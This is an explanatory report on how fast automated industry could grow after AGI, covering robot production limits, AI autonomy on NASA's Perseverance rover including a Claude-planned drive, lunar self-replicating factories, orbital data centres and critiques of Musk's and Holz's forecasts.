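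Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million unlikely. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. China can build such plants in six to nine months, while Western countries usually take two years or more. Binder estimates that one robot replaces about four workers, so 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people, around three times the number employed in American manufacturing.

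These findings contradict Binder less than they seem to. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures describe the first few years, when Binder also expects slow progress. But the findings do expose a weakness in his method. Input-output tables group thousands of products into each industry, so a shortage of one kind of gear does not show up in the average for machinery. Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same problem about advanced chips. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but acknowledged that he had not investigated in detail and that a large sector might hide a bottleneck.

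### Work that needs hands

Robots also have to be able to do the work. In Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sorts the tasks of a self-copying industrial economy by what it would take to automate them. More than half would disappear or could be done from a desk. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cranes, 8% involve looking at things or reading instruments, and the remaining 33% require movement and manual skill. Half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair.

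Binder argues that AI that can do every remote job could also learn to control robots, since remote work already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, which shows that a machine can do skilled physical work when something intelligent controls it. A system that could write excellent legal briefs but not learn to drive a crane would not meet Binder's definition of AGI, so his conclusions would not apply to it.

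The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks robots lack something more basic, a humanlike sense of touch. Human dexterity depends on about 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of the hand, which roboticists have hardly tried to reproduce. Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one but thinks most production does not need that much dexterity. People with amputated arms farm and weld using a hook with two metal fingers and almost no sense of touch. An engineer can also bolt a welding torch to a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it.

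Recent progress supports Binder's view, at least on simple tasks. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of manipulation challenges he judged too hard for existing systems. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder set, which no robot has completed. Fitting bundles of flexible wires into cars and other machines also remains overwhelmingly manual work. Binder's argument is weaker on construction, because he thinks most building work looks coarse enough for machines but has not gone through the tasks one by one.

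Repair would probably be among the last jobs to be automated, because every breakdown is different and the broken part is often hard to reach. By Binder's figures, it makes up about 6% of all tasks. If people did only repair, and everyone could retrain, production could grow about 17-fold, or roughly four doublings, before it ran out of repairers. Binder makes a similar argument for any remaining one task in 20, and adds that somebody would probably have automated it by the time the economy had grown 20-fold. It is a reasonable argument that a few human tasks would not stop the early doublings, but they could still slow them, because retraining takes time.

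### Regulation and demand

Governments could block the expansion of automated industry. Binder thinks stopping it everywhere would be very hard, because the industry could move to whichever country allowed it, and that country would soon be richer and better armed than the rest. But countries do not always match their competitors. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while neighbouring France kept its own running. The pressure would be greater if a rival's industry doubled every year, but a country might also respond by negotiating limits or threatening the rival before it got too far ahead. Local rules could also limit expansion, since every new mine and power line needs a site.

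Demand is less of a problem at first. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. After that, demand is less certain. One reader asked Binder why anyone would keep expanding production if people had enough, and another reader answered that an arms race has no natural end. Growth beyond the first few doublings could therefore depend on whether governments or companies were competing for power.

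Moorhouse interviewed Binder in July 2026. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair, because Binder assumes full automation and calculates what would follow. He describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen. His work gives people who expect AGI, capable robots and permissive governments a good reason to expect very fast growth. It shows people who doubt any of the three which of their doubts matters, but gives them little reason to drop it.

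### The heat limit

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. Six doublings would raise energy use to 1,280 trillion watts, or about 1% of the sunlight absorbed. This would take six years at one doubling a year, or about 210 years at 2% growth a year.

If the extra 1% all came from fuels, it would add an average of about 2.4 watts of heat to each square metre of the Earth, roughly three-fifths of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On the usual estimate that such a doubling warms the planet by 3°C, the waste heat alone would eventually add a little under 2°C. The next doubling of energy use would add about as much warming again.

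Energy use might grow more slowly than output, but heavy industry has limited room for savings. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that physics allows.

Solar power adds less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. Panels still warm the planet somewhat, since they are usually darker than the land they cover. If a panel turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity and reflects 10%, then on grassland that reflects 20%, it would add about half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used. On pale desert that reflects 35%, it would add about 1.25 units. A nuclear or coal power station adds 2.5 to 3 units, and coal also adds carbon dioxide.

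Solar power would be limited by land instead. Binder's thin panels produce about 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, so supplying 1,280 trillion watts would take 32 million square kilometres of them, slightly more than the area of Africa. Davidson and Hadshar's calculation that the number of robots could eventually double within days allows for 100 trillion robots using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about eight times as much power. Long before that, farms, forests and industry would be competing for the same land. Collectors in orbit would take up no land, and factories beside them would release their heat into space, which is one reason people give for moving heavy industry off the Earth.

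## What AI does in space exploration now

Machines in space mostly take pictures, make measurements and, on Mars, drive short distances between rocks. AI helps them do more of this in a day and helps people work through the data they send back.

### Signal delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A person controlling a distant machine must wait for a picture to arrive and then for the command to reach the machine, so the round-trip delay matters most.

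| Destination | One-way delay | Round trip | Effect on remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | Operators can steer slowly, as Soviet drivers did with the Lunokhod rovers in the 1970s |
| Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 8 to 48 minutes | Operators send a plan and see the result later |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 1.1 to 1.8 hours | A spacecraft has to deal with sudden problems alone |
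| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | Operators can set goals but cannot help with anything urgent |

At its usual pace of about 90 metres an hour, NASA's Perseverance rover could drive more than 70 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving the command to stop (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Delay is a bigger problem for short missions. If a lander on one of Jupiter's moons had batteries for three weeks and its operators sent one plan a day, they would have only about 20 chances to respond to what it found.

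### How Perseverance drives

Perseverance, which is about the size of a car, landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in February 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it and operates it. People on Earth choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and a self-driving system called AutoNav finds a way between them. It repeats the same steps as the rover moves:

1. Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions. The software compares the pictures to work out distances, then builds a map of the terrain's height.
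2. The software generates many possible paths and ranks them by how good they look on a quick estimate.
3. Starting from the top of the list, it checks whether the rover could follow each path safely. This takes most of the computing time, so it stops after a limited number of checks.
4. The rover takes the best path that passed.

NASA reports that the rover's driving software analyzes terrain up to 15 metres ahead, considers each wheel separately and avoids areas that operators have marked as off limits. Earlier rovers had trouble with closely spaced obstacles and had to stop and compute before each stretch of driving.

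Machine learning could improve how a rover's software ranks possible paths. If the only safe path is near the bottom of the list, the software wastes time checking unsafe ones or reaches its limit on checks before finding it. *MLNav* (2022) proposes using a learned model to rank promising paths first while the original safety check still determines which ones the rover may take. A mistake by the model would therefore waste time but would not by itself send the rover into a rock. In simulations described in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020), learned rankings greatly reduced the number of checks, and the rover reached its goal at least as often as before.

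*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, which the Opportunity rover took 14 years to reach. In October 2026 Perseverance passed Opportunity's total driving distance, having covered 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years, compared with Opportunity's 45.16 in almost 15. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* calls this comparison unfair because Opportunity ran on solar power and Perseverance uses plutonium.

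Curiosity, which also uses plutonium, is a better comparison. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance matched Curiosity's total distance in about a third of the time. They credit both faster onboard computing and a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites, so AI explains some of the threefold gain, but probably not all of it.

The Perseverance rover steered itself around hazards for 75% of its driving distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23%, according to Maimone and colleagues. They also repeat NASA's frequent claim that 90% of the driving was autonomous, but that figure probably includes drives in which the software mapped the ground without choosing the route. The rover was slightly faster when it steered itself, at 93 metres an hour against 82, although operators may have kept control on the most difficult ground.

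Mars has no satellite navigation, so Perseverance also has to work out its own position. The rover tracks its movement by comparing successive pictures, but small errors add up. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports that the resulting uncertainty limited its longest autonomous drive to 699.9 metres over three days. In February 2026 the rover matched its pictures to a map made from orbit and corrected its position estimate without help from Earth. This should allow drives of several kilometres on a single plan.

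### Scheduling and choosing targets

Until October 2023, operators gave each of Perseverance's activities a fixed start time. They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they left generous margins, and the rover often sat idle or ran its heaters longer than necessary. The rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so it has to nap during the day, and staying awake while idle wastes energy.

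The Perseverance mission switched to software called the Onboard Planner on 5 October 2023, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). The software makes a new schedule whenever an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. It can start heating a motor later on a warm day and use spare energy for activities that operators have listed as optional. To save computing time, it does not reconsider an activity after scheduling it, so the schedule may not be the best possible.

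*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, in which 96% of optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to what the rover did. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in scientific productivity. Over five years, a 10% gain from a software update equals about six months of extra work.

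But the update took a long time. Development began in 2016, testing on the mission's software began in 2021, and more than 150 staff completed training before the planner took over. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A rover on Mars that drains its battery may never turn back on, and nobody can go there to restart it.

Other software helps choose what to study. AEGIS searches the rover's pictures for rocks that match criteria set by scientists, then aims an instrument at them before anyone on Earth has seen the pictures. On Curiosity, AEGIS picked the kind of rock scientists wanted 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% for aiming blindly. Perseverance's X-ray instrument also spends longer on spots whose chemistry looks interesting. In both cases, people decide in advance what counts as interesting.

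### Drives planned by a language model

In December 2025 JPL tested a general AI model for choosing the Perseverance rover's waypoints, a job that people had done for 28 years. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that the team used Anthropic's Claude models, which can interpret images as well as text. The models studied orbital images and slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

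Before sending the commands to Perseverance, engineers tested them on a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, together about 1% of the distance it had covered by then.

JPL describes the route as made without input from human route planners. That seems to apply to Claude's draft, because Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers made minor changes before sending it. The drivers adjusted the route at a narrow corridor because ground-level images, which Claude did not have, showed the sand ripples beside it more clearly. The engineers had also given Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.

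The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time it takes to plan a route, a forecast based on two drives and reported by the company that sells the model. Even if the forecast is correct, the method would reduce work on Earth without shortening the signal delay. The trial is more interesting as evidence of generality. Engineers spent years developing AutoNav, which can only drive, while Claude was a commercial model that people also use to write emails and software. Still, Claude did one well-defined part of the job, and people had plenty of time to check the result.

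### Telescopes, satellites and orbital traffic

AI has probably helped astronomers most with sorting data. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, but dark spots and eclipsing pairs of stars can cause similar dips. Christopher Shallue, then at Google, and the astronomer Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on about 15,000 signals from NASA's Kepler telescope that people had already classified. In 2017 they announced that it had helped them find Kepler-90i, an eighth planet around a star with seven known ones. Kepler had recorded the planet's signal years earlier, but the signal was too weak to stand out. Shallue and Vanderburg still had to rule out other explanations before calling it a planet.

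Satellites also take far more pictures of the Earth than people can examine. In 2020 Martin Brandt and colleagues reported that they had trained a neural network on about 90,000 trees they had outlined by hand, then used it to count about 1.8 billion trees across 1.3 million square kilometres of the western Sahara and its surroundings. Counting them all by hand would have taken too much labour, so automation made a new kind of measurement possible.

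Satellites also have to avoid one another. SpaceX told American regulators that its Starlink satellites made about 50,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2024. The satellites plan these manoeuvres automatically, which a company with thousands of satellites could hardly do by hand. Most of this is conventional orbital calculation that needs little machine learning. In a 2019 European Space Agency competition to predict collision risks from past warnings, most teams did worse than a simple rule that assumed the latest estimate would not change.

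### What current systems cannot do

Perseverance's operators still solve most unexpected problems. In autumn 2024 the rover began to climb a slope that looked easy, but its wheels slipped badly in the loose soil. According to Maimone and colleagues, the operators noticed rocks poking out on the northern side, guessed that the ground there would be firmer, and got the rover across by driving it sideways and backwards.

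Later that year, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so plain that its software could not find enough features in its images to track its movement. That stretch accounted for 42% of all such failures in the mission. The operators turned off the usual safety stop and required a successful position check only every 20 metres. They could justify this because they knew that the rover's design allows it to free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance, information the software did not have.

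The rover's operators also improvise with tools. An instrument used to look for organic chemicals lost its focusing mechanism in January 2024, so they now focus it by moving the whole robotic arm to within half a millimetre of the right distance. In 2025 they wanted to use it on the loose powder left by the drill, but the powder was too uneven, so they flattened it with a metal plate designed to detect contact with the ground.

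AGI would have to reason this way, noticing that something is wrong, understanding why and finding a new use for the equipment available. Repairs would also need spare parts and a robot with suitable hands. Nobody has fixed the broken focusing mechanism, and even an AI that knew exactly how could not do it with the tools on the rover.

Manufacturing from local material needs even more equipment. RTTNews' *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Sets Record For Total Distance Driven* (2026) notes that an experiment on the Perseverance rover made oxygen from the carbon dioxide in Mars's air. It produced 122 grams over about two years of occasional runs, enough for one person for about three and a half hours. Making metal parts or electronics would take mines, furnaces and precise machine tools. Industry on the Moon would need much the same.

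AGI would also have to run close to where the work is. An AGI in a data centre on Earth could control a robot on the Moon fairly well, but with a robot on Mars it would face the same delay as a human operator. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, suggests putting intelligent systems in the rovers. Power makes that difficult, since Perseverance's generator supplied about 110 watts at launch and a single data-centre AI chip can use around 700.

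Radiation is another problem because it corrupts computer memory. Perseverance's main processors can withstand it but are slow. A commercial phone-type chip on the rover runs more than 20 times as fast, but at least 46 bits of its memory have become unreliable. Operators block off the faulty memory, run each position calculation at least twice and accept the result only if two answers agree. A large AI model would need far more memory. Engineers could make models smaller, or send a bigger power source and a shielded computer to a base that served many robots. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so high intelligence does not inherently require a data centre.

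### Crewed and robotic missions

A person on site would solve many of these problems far faster. In December 1972, two Apollo 17 astronauts drove about 36 kilometres on the Moon in three days and brought back 110 kilograms of rock and soil. Perseverance took more than four years to drive that far, and its samples are still on Mars.

Sending people to Mars is difficult because of what it takes to keep them alive and bring them home. The Perseverance rover weighs just over a tonne, according to ČT24's *Vozítko Perseverance překonalo rekord ve vzdálenosti ujeté na jiném světě*. The type of Atlas V rocket that launched it can carry about 17 tonnes to low Earth orbit. NASA's 2009 reference plan for sending six people to Mars required about 850 tonnes in low Earth orbit, about 50 times that rocket's capacity, even with nuclear engines.

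| | Perseverance | NASA's 2009 plan for a crew of six |
|---|---|---|
| Mass needed in low Earth orbit | 17 tonnes at most | About 850 tonnes |
| Life support | None | About 900 days of air, water and food |
| Return | The rover stays on Mars | Everyone has to come back |

A person needs roughly 5 kilograms of oxygen, food and drinking water a day, so six people would need about 27 tonnes over 900 days without recycling. Recycling water and air would cut this considerably, but the equipment would have to work for two and a half years or be simple enough for the crew to repair. The crew would also need living space and protection from radiation. Most of the 850 tonnes is fuel and the vehicles to carry it, because everything that goes to Mars and back has to be accelerated and slowed down several times.

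Returning even a small load from Mars is hard. In 2024 NASA said its plan to bring home Perseverance's samples, about half a kilogram of material, could cost as much as $11 billion. A crew would need a much larger rocket to leave Mars, and it would have to work the first time.

These differences are the main reason many people expect machines to go first. A robot can spend years in a cramped spacecraft, and its owners can accept a one-way trip or a fairly high chance of failure. The strongest practical argument for sending people is their on-site judgment, which AGI might provide without life support. That would weaken the scientific case for crews, but some people would still want to live on other planets.

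Even plans for crewed missions often involve sending machines ahead. In NASA's 2009 Mars plan, a lander would use the planet's air to make oxygen for the crew's ascent rocket, and the crew would not leave Earth until the tanks were full.

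## Building industry in orbit and on the Moon

A company that wants a factory in space can launch all of it from Earth, or launch a few machines that make the rest from local material. Launching everything is simpler but expensive. Making things on site saves launches, but only if the first machines can produce most of what the next ones need.

### Launch cost and closure

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket carries cargo to low Earth orbit for about $3,400 a kilogram, the public price that Turyshev (2026) uses as a benchmark in *Orbital Data Centers*. Launching a tonne of steel therefore costs about $3.4 million, thousands of times the price of the steel. Delivering cargo to the Moon costs even more. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles requires putting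 about four kilograms into low Earth orbit.

These prices make closure important, which is the share of its own parts and materials that an industrial system can make. A system that makes 99% of its own mass still needs one tonne from Earth for every hundred tonnes it adds. That is affordable for a small factory, but the imports double each time the factory doubles in size.

| Mass of lunar industry before it doubles | Imports at 90% closure | At 99% | At 99.9% |
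|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 32,000 tonnes (after 5 doublings) | 3,200 tonnes | 320 tonnes | 32 tonnes |
| 1 million tonnes (after 10 doublings) | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

Cutting the imported share tenfold lets the industry double only a little over three more times before its imports outgrow what rockets can deliver. After that, it has to make everything it needs itself or grow no faster than rockets can supply it.

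Chips are the hardest part to make. Electronics account for about 5% of the mass of the first machines that Metzger and colleagues propose, and the chips are only a small part of that, so they are cheap to ship at first. Making them takes clean rooms, very pure chemicals and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML's most advanced lithography machine weighs about 150 tonnes, and a chip plant needs many other machines. It makes sense to import chips for as long as possible, but Metzger and colleagues calculate that if the industry grows exponentially, within a few decades even the chips will cost too much to launch.

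### Six generations of lunar machines

A NASA study in 1980 described a complete self-copying factory that would weigh about 100 tonnes. Metzger and his colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center propose to land much less and improve the equipment on the Moon. Their first set would weigh about 7.7 tonnes and contain five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots to assemble the parts, and a power station.

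This set cannot copy itself. It makes cruder machines out of poor alloys, and these machines, which must be 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough, then make better ones. The researchers compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and working forward to the present, except that engineers on Earth already know how everything works and can send the difficult parts.

| Generation | What the industry can make | Share of its electronics made on the Moon |
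|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | None |
| 2 | The same, then plastics, rubber and some chemicals | A few crude components |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, circuit boards | 90% |
| 4 | Advanced materials, lithography machines | 95% |
| 5 | Robots and computer chips | 99% |
| 6 | Everything it needs | 100% |

In the base case, each generation lasts two years and the machines work as fast as they can. Earth sends 41 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. In the slower case, the machines make parts at half that rate. Earth sends only 12 tonnes, but the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots, and the benefits arrive about eight years later. The slower case needs fewer launches because the industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make its own chips, so most of its growth comes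 after imports stop.

The results depend heavily on printer speed. Metzger and colleagues assume each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, while the commercial printers they knew of made 0.10 to 0.15. At the assumed speed, and with sunlight 70% of the time, eight printers would make about 49 tonnes in two years, enough for two or three sets of the heavy second-generation machines. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, they would make about 10 tonnes, roughly half a set, and each generation could take as long as ten years. The researchers suggest printing moulds instead and casting the parts in metal, which would be much faster.

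Sunlight matters almost as much. Some places near the Moon's poles are lit for most of the month, but elsewhere the night lasts two weeks. If the machines ran 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry's growth would fall by more than a factor of ten.

AGI would most affect the study's assumption about robot speed, which is that one robot takes four to eight weeks to assemble each machine. Earth would have to send about 83 tonnes if robots were three times slower, and about 12 if they were three times faster. People on Earth would control the first robots by moving virtual copies of them, which would hide the signal delay. The study leaves out these operators' wages, which an AGI on Earth could save. Robots in the asteroid belt or on Mars would be too far away to control this way and would have to carry much better computers, but the researchers expect early lunar chips to be cruder than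 those from Earth.

The model is a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time, and the researchers call their assessment very rough. The last column of the table lists targets they entered, so the model shows how fast industry could grow if each generation met its target, but not whether the targets can be met. They also estimate that once the industry is established, its energy use could triple every year, overtaking that of the United States in 11 years and reaching a million times the US level 12 years later. Energy use would double every seven or eight months, faster than Binder's estimates for today's production methods on Earth, where mines, suppliers and repair shops already exist.

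### The cost of starting

Metzger and colleagues estimate that launching the equipment for the 12-tonne plan to low Earth orbit would cost about half a billion dollars, assuming $10,000 a kilogram. In *Import AI 480* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a rough estimate for Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is testing. He puts the cost of landing 12 to 41 tonnes at $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices, including the flights to refuel the ship in orbit.

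Clark presents this as cheap, which it is for a national space programme, but it works out at $100,000 to $125,000 per kilogram landed. That is about three times what the older study's figures imply, because those figures cover only the trip to low Earth orbit. At $100,000 a kilogram, importing the 320 tonnes that a 32,000-tonne industry needs at 99% closure would cost $32 billion, and importing the 10,000 tonnes for a million-tonne industry would cost $1 trillion.

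Transport is probably the smaller part of the start-up cost. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping* leaves out the cost of developing the machines. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) tries to include it, along with the cost of an outpost where people could repair the machines. It estimates that the two together would take less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station. Those budgets total more than $30 billion a year, so development and the outpost could cost about $10 billion a year throughout the start-up.

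### Data centres in orbit

Computing in orbit could become a business much sooner than manufacturing on the Moon, because a satellite full of chips can earn money without a lunar factory. Turyshev, of JPL, lists Google and SpaceX among the companies that have published studies or filed plans for orbital data centres.

The main attraction of orbit is constant sunlight. A satellite that orbits above the line between day and night is almost never in the Earth's shadow, so it needs few batteries. Its panels receive a nearly constant 1,361 watts per square metre, roughly five times the average in a sunny desert. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) adds that such a satellite would avoid competition for water, permit delays and local opposition.

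Permits and grid connections may matter more to the case for orbital computing than the cost of electricity. Turyshev cites projections that American data centres will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, up from 176 in 2023. He argues that there is enough energy overall, but that the bottleneck is often connecting reliable power to the right place on time. If so, orbital computing would become less attractive wherever governments and utilities connected new power stations faster.

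Heat is the best-known objection to data centres in orbit, but cooling them is possible. A data centre on Earth can blow air over its chips or pump water past them. In a vacuum, the heat can leave only as infrared radiation from large panels called radiators. The area they need falls with the fourth power of their temperature, so a radiator that runs 10% hotter, measured from absolute zero, can be about a third smaller. The chips limit how hot it can get. Turyshev calculates that a satellite supplying one megawatt to its chips would need 2,500 square metres of radiators, less than half the area of its solar panels, which would cover 5,640 square metres.

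Some supporters overstate how much energy moving data centres to orbit would save. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that cooling takes about 58% of the energy used by data centres on Earth. That looks much too high for modern ones, since Google reports that cooling and everything else besides computing add only about 9% to its data centres' electricity use.

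Weight is a bigger problem than heat. Turyshev estimates that an orbital data centre would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplied to its chips. At 40 kilograms, a one-gigawatt centre would weigh 40,000 tonnes, or 400 Starship loads of 100 tonnes. To match the $10,000 to $40,000 a kilowatt that comparable infrastructure costs on the ground, it could spend only $250 to $1,000 a kilogram on building and launching its satellites. Falcon 9's launch price is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Even with free launches, the orbital centre would cost more than ground infrastructure if its satellites cost more than $1,000 a kilogram to build.

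*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* proposes making orbital AI hardware lighter by putting chips between a layer of solar cells and a thin radiator, with no separate panels, cooling structures or long power cables. The cells would supply up to 370 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt would need at least 2.7 square kilometres of them. The chips would be far apart, so the design suits running finished models better than training new ones, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

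Radiation and breakdowns shorten the time in which a satellite can earn back its cost. Radiation gradually weakens solar cells and can corrupt memory, as it has on the Perseverance rover. Turyshev's cost model does not include repair crews, and operators would instead launch spare and replacement satellites. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a satellite would not need to last for decades, but every replacement would need another launch. Robots with AGI might make repairs worthwhile, although they would still need spare parts from Earth.

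The link to the ground limits what orbital data centres can do. Services that exchange a lot of data with users would soon fill that link, while a long training run whose data is already on board would not. Turyshev considers processing other satellites' images and adding computers to communications networks the most credible early uses. For general computing, he thinks orbit can compete only if satellites are very cheap to build and launch, last a long time, are in use most of the time and send little data to Earth.

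### Musk's industrial plans

Elon Musk is pursuing several parts of this. SpaceX has merged with xAI, his AI company, so one business now develops rockets, satellites and AI models. According to the magazine Mother Jones, SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, which Musk also runs, have broken ground on a chip plant northwest of Houston called Terafab. It would supply chips for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots and for SpaceX's computing. Musk expects its output to reach at least $1 trillion, presumably per year. By comparison, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had revenue of about $120 billion in 2025.

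SpaceX also plans satellites called Star Mind for large computing networks in orbit. The News International's *Elon Musk proposes Moon mass driver for Petawatt-scale AI compute* describes the next stage, a magnetic track on the Moon that would fling AI satellites into deep space. The physics is sound because the Moon has no air and escaping it takes only about a twentieth as much energy per kilogram as escaping the Earth. Musk claims that such a launcher could add a petawatt (a million gigawatts) of AI satellites every year.

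At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a petawatt of satellites would weigh 40 billion tonnes, about 20 times the world's annual steel production. Launching them from the Moon would take as much electricity as the world generates in a year, even with a perfectly efficient launcher. Satellites ten times lighter would still weigh twice as much as a year's steel production. The plan therefore needs an enormous lunar industry before the launcher can do what Musk describes. Terafab's chips would come from Texas, so that industry would have to import them or build its own chip plants.

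### Checking Holz's forecast

The French technology site Clubic reports a forecast by David Holz, founder of the AI image company Midjourney. If a space industry starts modestly in 2030 and doubles every year, he expects humanity to reach Type I on the Kardashev scale in 2064 and Type II in 2098. If it doubles every two years, the dates are 2096 and 2165. Musk replied that production on the Moon and Mars would grow much faster than that until it reached natural limits.

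Holz's arithmetic is roughly right. Thirty-four doublings multiply output by about 17 billion, so a Type I civilisation's 10¹⁶ watts in 2064 implies a seed of about 0.6 megawatts in 2030, a few times the power of the International Space Station. Type II requires another ten-billion-fold increase, or 33 more doublings. The size of the seed matters far less than the doubling time, which Holz takes as given. Starting with a thousand times as much power would bring each date forward by only ten years.

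Incomplete closure would limit yearly doubling long before 2064. By 2050 the industry would supply about 600 gigawatts. If it weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it would have added about 12 million tonnes in the previous year. At 99% closure, it would have had to import 120,000 tonnes of that, which would take 1,200 Starship loads just to reach low Earth orbit. Ten years later, the imports would be a thousand times larger. Holz's dates therefore require practically full closure, including chips, by about the middle of the century.

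The best lunar sites would also fill up. Elvis (2026) estimates in *No cities on the Moon* that kilometre-tall solar towers on the sunniest crater rims near the lunar poles could generate about three gigawatts. An industry on Holz's schedule would need more than that in 2043 and would then have to spread into orbit or to places with two-week nights. Most of a Type I industry would have to be off the Earth anyway because of the heat it would release.

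The last doublings before Type II are the hardest to imagine. Collectors producing 10²⁶ watts would weigh about two-fifths as much as the Moon if they weighed 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's thin solar film, turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity and orbited the Sun at the Earth's distance. Half of them would have to be added in the final year. Collectors closer to the Sun would need less material, but building them would still mean taking apart a large piece of a moon or planet within a year or two.

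### Water on the Moon

Musk has also spoken of a "self-growing" city on the Moon. Elvis and his fellow astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell calculated how long the city's water would last, assuming a generous one billion tonnes of ice in craters near the poles. Without recycling, a city of a million people would use it up in about 2.4 years, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The moon could support permanent settlements, just not the giant cities*. With 98% recycling, as on the International Space Station, the ice would last just over a century. The best current estimates of the ice are about 30 times lower, which would cut that to about four years. That smaller supply would last a town of 10,000 people several centuries.

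Elvis suggests better recycling, farms that use less water, imports from asteroids or finding more ice, since surveys so far reach only a few metres down. His calculation is a strong objection to a large lunar city in the near future, but a weaker one to a robotic industry, because robots don't need food or drinking water. The industry would still need hydrogen and carbon from the ice for plastics and chemicals. Hydrogen-fuelled spacecraft would use up the ice faster, and the fuel they burned could not be recycled. Metzger and colleagues also consider the ice a limited resource and want to move the centre of the industry to the asteroid belt as quickly as possible.

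### Starship and Musk's dates

All of these plans need cheaper launches, and SpaceX is still testing Starship, the rocket that would provide them. According to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026), Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight. On the 15th flight, in November, it released 26 Starlink satellites, stayed in space for most of a day and returned to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the upper stage for the first time. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that after a low-fuel alarm, the booster cut short the burn that should have returned it to the tower, and SpaceX lost it in the Gulf of Mexico.

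SpaceX had already caught boosters three times before it caught an upper stage, so it has now recovered both stages, but never on the same flight. To make launches cheap, it must also inspect and refly both stages quickly. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) notes that SpaceX has not yet demonstrated refuelling in orbit, which Clark's estimate for the Moon depends on.

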